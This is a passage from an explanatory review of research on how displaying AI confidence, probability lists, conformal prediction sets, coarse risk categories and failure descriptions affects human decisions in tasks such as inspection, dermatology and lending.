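New participants then saw either the original or the inflated confidence. Seeing the inflated confidence improved their accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. The improvement was largest for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time. In a repeat with British participants, inflating the confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

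This result may differ from Li and colleagues' because the advice was better. People alone were right on 64% of paintings, against 90% for the advice, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Li's participants scored 65% alone against the AI's 70%, so they had much less to gain from following it more. The advice in the four tasks was also an average of earlier participants' answers, used in place of a model's output, and none of the participants were experts.

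Miscalibrated probabilities may also help people after they stop using the model. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. During a practice phase, they had help from a network that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only labels.

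In a later test without the network, only the group that had seen the cautious numbers was better calibrated than at the start. Its reliability error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The novices had started out far too confident, and those who saw the cautious numbers seem to have learned to give less extreme ones. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) also found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's and stayed there afterwards, but in that study the change made most users' calibration worse.

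The obvious objection is that the screen now gives the user a false number. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their advice can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. A false number could lead to better decisions than a true one that people misread, but only for people with the habit it was designed to correct. If the decision threshold were 0.75, an inspector who read the numbers properly would rightly leave the gearbox shut when shown the true 0.70, but wrongly open it when shown the inflated 0.92. Users may also learn to discount inflated numbers, which would undo the benefit. Li and colleagues add that someone with an interest in the decision could adjust the confidence to suit themselves. Modest gains on quiz-like tasks don't seem enough to justify giving false probabilities to an inspector or a pathologist.

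### Aligning the probability with the user's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, propose an adjustment that avoids this objection. They start from the problem that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can lead a sensible person away from the best decision. An invented set of 400 photographs shows how this can happen.

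| Model's probability | Inspector's own view | Photographs | Faulty bearings | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | probably sound | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| 0.40 | suspicious | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 0.50 | probably sound | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 0.50 | suspicious | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 bearings at 0.40 are faulty, as are 100 of the 200 at 0.50. Yet with a threshold of 0.60, a suspicious inspector should open the gearbox at 0.40 and leave it shut at 0.50. This could happen if both the model and the inspector react to scratches. At 0.50, the inspector is usually suspicious because of the same scratches the model found. At 0.40, the suspicion more often comes from information the model lacks, such as a noise the technician heard.

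A sensible inspector would not guess this rule, because it means acting on the lower probability instead of the higher one. An inspector who treats a higher probability as a stronger reason to act will lose at least 25 cost units over the 400 photographs, whether they open both groups of suspicious bearings or neither. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such cases exist even when the user's own confidence is a reasonable guide.

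Their remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The system first asks for the inspector's view. Where it would otherwise have displayed 0.40, it then displays 0.70 to a suspicious inspector and 0.30 to one who thinks the bearing is probably sound. Each number is accurate for the photographs on which inspectors felt that way. To compute these numbers, the operator needs records of inspectors' first judgements. Inspectors have to accept the displayed number without adjusting it, because it already takes their view into account.

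The first evidence came from the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People who received advice did better than the advice alone only on city photographs, where the AI's confidence conflicted least with their own. Because there were only four tasks to compare, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advised caution and called for an experiment.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, gave their confidence that the drawn card was red, saw the AI's probability, and guessed again. The AI was calibrated by design, but the experimenters varied how well people's confidence fitted with the AI's by biasing which cards people saw.

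When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. But the groups had also seen differently biased cards, so the AI's alignment wasn't the only difference between them. A cleaner comparison kept the worst-aligned group's bias and used multicalibration to realign the AI's probabilities, which raised the figure by only 2 points. Multicalibration had removed a little under half of the largest conflict, so a better correction might help more.

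### When two good models disagree about the same person

Calibration is measured over groups of cases, so two well-calibrated models can give different probabilities for the same case. If experts follow whichever probability they see, their decisions will depend on an arbitrary choice between models. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a selective American university where admissions officers saw a score beside each of 19,545 applications.

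The researchers built two models that estimated an applicant's chance of admission from past decisions. They trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but when the researchers converted the probabilities into scores from 1 to 10, the two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

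Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.21). Larger disagreements produced no consistent pattern. The officers apparently didn't follow the score they saw, but an increase of up to about 1.1 points is still within the margin of error. That would be sizeable, since only about 4% of these applicants were admitted.

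Admissions differ from turbine inspection and pathology in ways that probably matter. No later test shows which applicants deserved a place, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. The university gave officers the scores as a rough guide to where to focus their attention. An inspector with one photograph and one probability has far less evidence to weigh against the probability, so the finding can't be applied to that case.

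### Confidence from language models

A language model such as ChatGPT can provide two measures of confidence, which aren't interchangeable. A developer may be able to read the probabilities the model computed for the words of its answer, or a user can ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later keep its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

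Calibration varies widely between models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points, though one of the models was small and answered only 16% of questions correctly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than a human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated guesser. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, so an organisation that chooses a model for its accuracy can't assume that the model's percentages are reliable.

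Even a well-calibrated language model may give its right and wrong answers similar confidence. Researchers measure how well confidence separates them with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. In its example, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar value, 0.714, for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which estimated its chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures and then attempted them.

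Users often see no percentage and judge the model's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's trust in answers with the models' internal confidence, and found that people's trust was generally less well calibrated. The gap narrowed when the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. This result is more promising than that of Li and colleagues' warnings, perhaps because the wording varied from answer to answer and so helped people decide which ones to doubt.

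A visible confidence level doesn't always change what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, and that the effect of confidence varied substantially with the quality of the AI's explanation. A fluent explanation could therefore outweigh a low percentage, even when that percentage is well calibrated.

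## Choosing how and when to display the probability: image labelling and skin lesions

Once a developer has checked a model's probabilities, someone has to decide whether to show users a word, a percentage, a row of numbers or a short list of possible answers. The differences between these displays are clearer with skin lesions than with bearings, because a doctor has to choose among several diagnoses. Suppose a model gives a dark spot a 0.60 probability of being a harmless mole, 0.30 of being melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and 0.10 of being a benign keratosis, a harmless scaly growth. If missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, the decision threshold for a biopsy is a melanoma probability of 0.10.

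| Display | What the screen shows | What it hides | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | mole | any doubt about the answer | quick to read |
| Label with a percentage | mole, 60% | how the other 40% divides between melanoma and keratosis | shows which labels to doubt |
| Probability of every class | mole 60%, melanoma 30%, keratosis 10% | none of the three probabilities | lets the doctor apply any threshold |
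| Shades of colour | all three names, the more probable ones in darker green | the exact numbers | easy to scan when there are many classes |
| Coarse category | melanoma risk above 10% | whether the risk is 11% or 90% | points directly to a decision |
| Set of possible answers | mole or melanoma | which of the two is more probable | narrows the choice, with a known error rate |

This doctor should take a biopsy, but the label alone suggests not taking one. The label with a percentage isn't enough to decide, because the other 40% could be all melanoma or all keratosis. The full list of probabilities is enough. So is the coarse category, but only because its designer already knew the threshold. A bearing inspector needs only one probability because there are only two possible answers.

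The full list is therefore the best display in theory, but people may read it slowly or use it badly, so the choice depends on how they use each display.

### Adding a percentage to the label

An early experiment found that people can respond sensibly to a model's confidence without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose between it and the model's. Half saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

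Participants who didn't see the model's confidence chose the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who did see it chose the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, even in a version of the task where they had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the model's answer. Showing the confidence therefore helped people judge when to trust the model, but their final answers were no more accurate.

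Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for people and for the model. When the model's confidence was high, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so trusting it more changed little, and when its confidence was low, their own answers were no better. Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. Someone who couldn't tell which of their own answers were good should therefore have followed the model every time, and seeing a low confidence could only have made them follow it less often.

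The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding a person's marital status from the model, but this made no significant difference. Each of the eight combinations of conditions had only nine participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Later experiments, including *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that people don't always respond to confidence so readily. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibrating the displayed score was not enough to align non-experts' decisions with the model's predictions. Decisions followed the predictions more closely after the researchers also adjusted the score using prospect theory, which describes how people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Participants did not report more trust in the model under any of the methods, so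 a survey about trust would have missed the change in their decisions.

### Shades of colour for sixteen possible answers

Whether showing a model's confidence makes people more accurate seems to depend on how accurate the model is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) tested this with three versions of an image classifier: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each of 135 online participants worked with one version and labelled 192 photographs of everyday things, such as bears, boats and ovens. The researchers had distorted most of the photographs, some almost beyond recognition.

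Participants chose one of 16 labels and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. After seeing the AI's advice, they gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. For 66 participants, the advice was a grid of all 16 labels, shaded from white for no confidence to dark green for very high confidence. The other 69 saw only the AI's top label, always in the same green.

Everyone improved on average between the first answer and the last, whichever classifier and display they had. The comparison between the two displays came out differently for each classifier:

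| Classifier | People with shades / label only | Odds of a correct final answer with shades | Odds of changing the first answer with shades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23 / 24 | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | 23 / 24 | no significant difference | 41% higher |
| More accurate | 20 / 21 | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These effects are modest. If people with the weak classifier got 70% right when they saw only the label, 23% lower odds of being right would reduce that to about 64% with the shades. With the strong classifier, an accuracy of 80% would rise to 82%.

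With the strong classifier, people changed their answers less often but did better, so they must have chosen more wisely when to change them. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who see only a label rely on the AI's generally good record and give up correct answers of their own, while a pale shade gives them a reason to keep those answers. For the weak classifier, they suspect poor calibration. Its confidence matched its accuracy least well of the three, so its dark greens may have persuaded people to accept wrong answers. It was also the least accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy.

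Unlike the other display, the shaded grid showed the AI's second and third choices as well as its confidence. Someone who had answered "bear" might see "dog" in pale green, look again and change to "dog", even though the AI's top label was "cat". Part of the extra switching may have come from these suggestions and not from the confidence shown. A fairer test of confidence would have shown only the top label, in a lighter or darker green. The groups were also small, and the analysis adjusted for how distorted the photographs were but apparently not for differences between participants, so the effects are less certain than their narrow margins of error suggest.

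In an earlier experiment, the same researchers looked more closely at how people combine such advice with their own view. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, used the same kind of photographs and the same green shades, but the advice appeared beside the photograph from the start. The 132 participants had help on 192 photographs and none on another 64. They did better with help from each of the three classifiers than without help, even though one classifier was worse than they were. With help from that classifier, they also did better than the classifier did on its own.

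The researchers estimated how well participants could have done by counting a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right alone. Participants came close to this score. When they were unsure of their own answer, they did far better than someone who always accepted the AI's top label, so they weren't just deferring to it. They could have beaten the score by recognising the right answer among the AI's paler suggestions when both first choices were wrong. Still, few other experiments have found people using advice this well.

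Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three reasons. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are guessing. Rating their confidence made them think about each answer. They also learned after every photograph whether they had been right. A turbine inspector has at most the first advantage, and an organisation would have to provide the other two.

The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem. People with a weak classifier did better with the shades than with no help, but they would have done better still with a plain label.

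### Probabilities for every diagnosis

Doctors diagnosing skin lesions benefited from seeing the full list. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. The researchers trained a neural network to distinguish seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. Participants worked through batches of 28 photographs, four of each diagnosis. They gave a diagnosis alone, then saw one of four kinds of help and could change their answer:

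- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the network's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar photographs with known diagnoses, which the network had picked from a database
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the seven probabilities. Seeing the earlier raters' choices also improved accuracy, but seeing the malignancy probability or the similar photographs did not. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a case with similar photographs and 4.6 seconds on one with the seven probabilities. They looked at fewer of the photographs as time went on.

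The malignancy probability did badly in the experiment because it doesn't distinguish between malignant diagnoses. A doctor who learns that a lesion has an 84% probability of being malignant still doesn't know which of three malignant diagnoses to choose. Tschandl and colleagues point out that the probability might still be useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy, where the exact diagnosis matters less.

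Participants used more of the list than its top line. When they changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the network's first choice, and they did so more often when the network gave that choice a much higher probability than it gave their own. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's first choice, it was usually the network's second or third. Besides recommending a diagnosis, the list let participants check the probability the network gave their own, which a single label with a percentage does not.

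Participants changed 15% of their diagnoses when they were confident and 38% when they were unsure. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly participants answered. Doctors with more than ten years' experience gained about 13 percentage points in accuracy on cases where they were unsure, and none where they were confident. Beginners often accepted advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they had been confident.

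This willingness to follow the network made participants less accurate when the probabilities were misleading. In a further test with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the displays so that the highest probability went to a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. The median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5% to a loss of 6.3%, and participants at every level of experience did worse. They couldn't detect the errors from the probabilities, because the wrong diagnoses now had the high probabilities that had belonged to the right ones. A real network could fail in a similar way on photographs unlike those in its training data.

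A later review, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, cites the study as showing that clinicians with AI do better than either alone. The figures don't show this complementarity for individual clinicians. They scored 77.0% with the network's help, while the network alone averaged 77.7% over the seven diagnoses in the benchmark test. The clear gain over the network came from combining its probabilities with the pooled judgements of many raters, which gave 81.0%, against 76.9% for the network alone on the same photographs. Bringing individual doctors to about the network's level is still useful where a doctor must decide anyway.

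A smaller test came closer to ordinary practice. Eleven doctors reviewed photographs of suspicious lesions they had treated in person, this time with the seven probabilities. They did not know that the patients had been theirs. They changed their decision from removal to monitoring for 7 of 45 benign lesions, and the researchers found no offsetting harm among the malignant lesions. The test had so few cases that it could easily have missed a rare and serious mistake.

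### A set of possible answers

A long list of probabilities takes time to read, and the user may not need to see the unlikely answers. *Conformal prediction* shortens the list so that it still contains the true answer a chosen share of the time. This share is called the *coverage*. The method works with any classifier, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated.

Suppose a clinic wants sets of diagnoses that contain the true one 90% of the time. It takes 99 lesions with known diagnoses that the model wasn't trained on. For each lesion, it records the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, then sorts the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 0.20, the screen displays every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20 for each new lesion.

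The rule works because a new lesion, when ranked with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of falling in the first 90 places, where the model assigns the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.20. The rule assumes only that any order of the 100 lesions is equally likely, which could stop being true if the camera or the group of patients changes.

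| Lesion | Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis | Set on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | mole |
| B | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | mole |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | mole or melanoma |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | mole or melanoma |
| E | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | all three |

The doctor can see from the length of the set how unsure the model is, and can concentrate on the diagnoses that remain. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from such sets. They randomly assigned online participants to one of three tasks: naming objects photographed from odd angles, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Participants had no help, the model's three most probable answers, or a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer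 about equally often. Participants first practised on 20 examples, then learned the right answer after each case in the test.

People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three answers in all three tasks, although they weren't always faster than people without help. Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people made use of the uncertainty the sets conveyed. They may be right, but the conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 answers in the three tasks, and a participant who picked from the list at random would have done better with a shorter one. Nobody in the experiment saw a probability or the model's ranking of the answers. The result therefore shows that a list of varying length is better than a fixed list of three, but not whether either is better than a display such as "mole 60%, melanoma 30%".

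Earlier evidence for prediction sets was even weaker. Cresswell and colleagues note that one proposal relied on simulated experts, and that a later study with real people only compared requiring them to choose from the set with letting them choose outside it. A third experiment found that sets helped people, but it used images selected because the model's top answer was wrong or the sets were small. The coverage guarantee no longer holds for images selected this way.

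Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue against sets on theoretical grounds. A user can turn a calibrated probability directly into a decision, but a set doesn't show how credible each of its answers is. Lesions C and D above produce the same set, though melanoma is twice as probable in D. Lesions A and B also share a set, which is more dangerous because that set omits melanoma even though B's melanoma probability of 0.15 is above the threshold for a biopsy.

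Coverage also holds only on average. Suppose 10 of 100 lesions are melanomas. Sets that contain the true diagnosis for 84 of the 90 benign lesions and only 6 of the 10 melanomas still reach 90% coverage. Hullman and colleagues observe that applied researchers sometimes wrongly describe coverage as certainty about the individual patient. A clinic can require 90% coverage within each of several groups of patients, but it then needs more checked cases.

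According to work that Hullman and colleagues cite, prediction sets are the ideal display for a cautious user who wants the worst possible outcome to be as mild as it can be. A doctor who must weigh a small risk of cancer against many unnecessary biopsies usually has a different goal. Sets seem most useful where there are dozens of possible answers and all mix-ups between them are about equally serious, and where the model's probabilities are too poorly calibrated to show.

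*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes that the person first list the answers they consider possible. An algorithm then combines this list with the model's output into a joint set, and limits how often that set omits a correct answer the person had listed. This gives the person's knowledge a defined role, although someone must still choose one answer from the set.

### Replacing the number with a category

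People could decide better with less information because they tend to average an AI's probability with their own estimate, even when they should adopt the AI's. Suppose a loan officer should approve an application when the probability of repayment is above 0.50, and the AI's probability already accounts for everything the officer can see. If the officer's estimate is 0.30 and the AI's is 0.60, the average is 0.45, and the officer wrongly refuses the loan.

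Now suppose the screen shows only "above 50%", and the officer knows that 80% of applicants in this category repay. The average of 0.30 and 0.80 is 0.55, so the officer approves, which is the right decision. The category groups a borderline applicant with stronger ones, so it raises the officer's estimate more than the exact probability would. The message is still true, unlike the inflated confidence that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested.

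The same category can also lead to a wrong decision. If the AI's probability is 0.95 and the officer's estimate is 0.10, averaging the exact numbers gives 0.525, and the officer correctly approves. With the category, the average is 0.45, and the officer wrongly refuses. Replacing exact probabilities with categories helps only when borderline cases of the first kind outnumber cases like this one.

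Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested the idea with 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned a bonus for approving loans that were repaid and refusing those that weren't. The two kinds of mistake cost the same, so the decision threshold was 0.50. Under their theory, the cut should go where someone relying on the AI alone would place it, which here was 0.50. They added cuts at 0.30 and 0.70 for comparison.

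| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| The AI's probability | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The exact probability produced no statistically significant gain over having no AI, which fits the early result on census incomes, but the category with the right cut did produce one. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with that category than with the probability. The other two cuts were no more useful than having no AI, so the gain didn't come from coarsening alone. Many organisations sort risks into coloured bands without working out where the borders should go, and these results suggest that they may be wasting the model's information.

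Following the AI on every application would have given 82% correct decisions. Even with the best display, the specialists fell 8 points short of that, because they kept overruling the AI with judgements that added no useful information. Dreyfuss and Hoong chose a setting where the human had no useful information beyond the AI's, which is also where coarsening the probability does the least harm. A turbine inspector who knows that the technician heard nothing unusual should leave the gearbox shut at a fault probability of 0.61 and perhaps open it at 0.99, but can't distinguish the two cases if the screen shows only "above 60%".

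A category, like a label, fixes the threshold in advance. When offered a choice at the end, 69 of the specialists wanted the probability, 45 wanted a category with a threshold they set themselves, and 35 wanted no AI. A sensible compromise might be to show the category first and let users open the exact number, though that would bring back the averaging for anyone who looked.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

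The designer also has to choose when to show the probability. If it appears from the start, a doctor may look for signs that confirm it and overlook others, a tendency known as *anchoring*. Asking for the doctor's own answer first keeps the probability from influencing that answer, but the doctor may then be too reluctant to change it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two arrangements in clinical imaging. Participants who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

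Recording an answer first therefore lowered reliance on the AI generally, without obviously helping people pick out its mistakes. That would help users who accept too much of the AI's advice, but hurt the loan specialists, who already trusted themselves too much. Dreyfuss and Hoong also varied the order and found no systematic effect on decisions, but the AI's output came first in only about a tenth of cases.

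A system that collects the person's answer first can also use it to decide whether to give advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried this with predictions of whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. In an earlier experiment on the same task, people had predicted best when they gave their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. But their first prediction had been better than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction made theirs worse.

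Noti and Chen trained a second model on 6,250 earlier human predictions. It used the defendant's details, the person's prediction and the algorithm's prediction to estimate whether the algorithm's advice was likely to help. Then 1,096 online participants each gave probabilities for 50 defendants under one of five rules for giving advice. The score below is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over predictions, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

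| When the advice appeared | Score | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 64% | 47% |
| After every prediction | 0.770 | 58% | 62% |
| At random | 0.755 | 56% | 61% |
| When the trained model expected it to help | 0.781 | 49% | 77% |
| Exactly when it was the better prediction | 0.825 | 62% | 80% |

The last rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing what the defendant went on to do, but it shows how much good timing could achieve. The trained model was right about when to give advice in 74% of cases, and it gave advice in 37%. Participants who used this model did slightly better than those who always saw the advice, and they accepted the advice far more often, 74% of the time compared with 31%. Perhaps they took the advice more seriously because it was rare, or worked out that it appeared mainly when their own prediction was doubtful.

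Selective advice improved the overall score, and participants who received it flagged fewer defendants who kept to their terms. But they missed about half of those who broke them, compared with 42% when advice followed every prediction. On this evidence, a court worried mainly about missed violations would have little reason to switch to selective advice.

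## Telling people where the model fails: reviews, satellite images and birds

If a model is overconfident on one kind of case, changing how it displays probabilities won't protect an inspector. If the bearing model gives 0.95 to photographs with glare but is right on only 60% of them, a percentage, a dark shade of green and a full list of probabilities will all mislead the inspector in the same way. But someone who tested the model may know about the glare and can warn the inspector with a behaviour description.

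Cabrera and colleagues expect such descriptions to improve the user's *mental model* of the AI, which is the user's idea of when the AI tends to be right and when it tends to fail. Users form one anyway as they work, but they often expect an AI to behave like a person and so overlook its failures. A heatmap is meant to explain why the model gave an answer, whereas a behaviour description reports how the model usually does on similar cases. Cabrera and colleagues recommend simple descriptions that help the user decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. They would describe only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

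A description of a failure can help users until a developer fixes it. Cabrera and colleagues say that fixing a neural network can be difficult, because removing one failure often causes others and the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find.

### An AI with planned mistakes

Each of the 225 online workers in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment judged 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The satellite images came from ten classes and the birds from ten species. Participants who were given behaviour descriptions saw one on 10 of the 30 cases.

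There was no real model. The researchers decided in advance how many of the labels would be right in each group of cases:

| Group | Labels that were right | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 19 of 20 | drawn from all reviews | drawn from all images | drawn from all ten species |
| Weak group 1 | 2 of 5 | under 50 words | clouds and glaciers | cactus wrens and house wrens |
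| Weak group 2 | 1 of 5 | more than three exclamation marks | meadows and golf courses | red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

For reviews, the description gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review, such as 20%. For images, it gave the share of cases in which the AI confused the two classes.

The AI was right on 22 of the 30 cases, or 73.3%, but the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. Using an AI that was really 90% accurate would have made the task too long, because the weak groups could then have made up only about 8% of the cases instead of a third. This discrepancy may have affected the comparisons between participants with and without descriptions, although Cabrera and colleagues argue that it can't have, since it was the same for both. Participants without descriptions had no explanation for why the AI failed far more often than they had been told, which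 could have made the descriptions look more useful than they would if everyone had known the true accuracy.

The researchers excluded 13 people who failed an attention check and three who scored below 10%, leaving about 23 in each condition. They tested whether average scores differed across the three conditions by more than expected by chance, then compared the conditions in pairs.

| Task | Difference among the three conditions | Descriptions compared with no AI (95% interval) |
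|---|---|---|
| Reviews | *F*(2, 64) = 9.18, *p* < 0.001 | 6 to 22 points higher, *p* < 0.001 |
| Satellite images | *F*(2, 67) = 0.63, *p* = 0.534 | no significant difference |
| Birds | *F*(2, 65) = 3.98, *p* = 0.023 | 0 to 16 points higher, *p* = 0.048 |

The result for satellite images isn't surprising, because people alone got about 90% right, far more than the AI, and those who had the AI spotted its mistakes on clouds and golf courses without any warning. Someone who followed the AI in the main group and relied on their own judgement, at 90% accuracy, in the weak groups would get 28 of 30 right, or 93%. Even a perfect response to the descriptions would therefore have added only about 3 points.

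Only the bird task showed complementarity, and only among participants who saw descriptions. They had to beat an AI that was right on just 73.3% of the birds. Complementarity would have been much harder to achieve if the AI had been right on 90%, as the researchers had told participants it was.

Participants also rated how helpful the AI was, how likely they were to use it again and how much they trusted it. Most of the ratings were favourable, and the descriptions did not significantly affect any of them.

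### What the descriptions added to the AI

An organisation that already uses an AI needs to know whether people do better when descriptions are added to the AI's label than with the label alone. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between these two conditions in any of the three tasks. For reviews and birds, people with descriptions did significantly better than people without the AI, while people with only its label did not. This isn't evidence that the descriptions helped, because one gain can just reach statistical significance and another just miss it when the difference between them is no bigger than chance would produce.

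Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions work by helping people correct the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more elsewhere. The best evidence that they help with corrections comes from the woodpecker images, where people who saw descriptions were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the label. The result is probably not due to chance, since the test for any difference among the three conditions gave *p* = 0.002 on these images, or 0.018 when multiplied by nine to account for the nine groups of cases tested. But people without the AI also did better on the woodpeckers than people who saw only the label. They could already tell the two species apart, so the description mostly undid harm that the AI had caused. In the other five groups where the AI was weak, the researchers found no significant differences between conditions.

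The woodpecker description was also more informative than it would be in practice. The researchers chose these images by their true species, so the description appeared only when the right answer was one of the two woodpeckers. A real system would have to rely on the model's label, and would show the description whenever that label was one of the two, even if the bird was another species.

The evidence for greater reliance comes from the main group, where the AI was right on 19 of 20 cases, so people had to follow it to score high. On reviews, people with only the label scored between 3 and 24 points higher than people without the AI, and people with descriptions between 10 and 31 points higher. The midpoints of these intervals, 13.5 and 20.5, suggest that the descriptions added about 7 points, or between one and two reviews out of 20. An interval of the same width around 7 would run from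 about −4 to 18, so the descriptions may have had no effect. For satellite images, the same calculation gives a gain of 1 point.

The idea is still plausible, because someone who knows that an AI's mistakes are mostly of one kind has more reason to trust it on everything else. But by a rough calculation from these intervals, an experiment would need about 70 people in each condition, three times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a 7-point difference.

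Participants with descriptions also improved during the task, by about 0.6 points per case on reviews and 0.3 on birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points in total. Cabrera and colleagues call this result exploratory, and they didn't test whether these participants improved faster than the others. People can also learn about an AI's failures without descriptions. One participant who saw only the labels noticed that the AI usually got the main type of bird right but the exact species wrong, a rule that covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers.

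### Why people didn't reverse the AI's answers

In the review task, people can leave much of a description's value unused. A review is either genuine or deceptive, so if the AI's label is right only 20% of the time, the opposite label is right 80% of the time. The table compares four strategies. It assumes that people's own judgement is right on 56% of reviews in every group, which was the overall accuracy of people without the AI.

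| Strategy | Main group (20) | Short reviews (5) | Many exclamation marks (5) | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use own judgement throughout | 11.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 16.8 (56%) |
| Always follow the AI | 19 | 2 | 1 | 22 (73%) |
| Follow the AI, but ignore it in the weak groups | 19 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 24.6 (82%) |
| Follow the AI, but reverse it in the weak groups | 19 | 3 | 4 | 26 (87%) |

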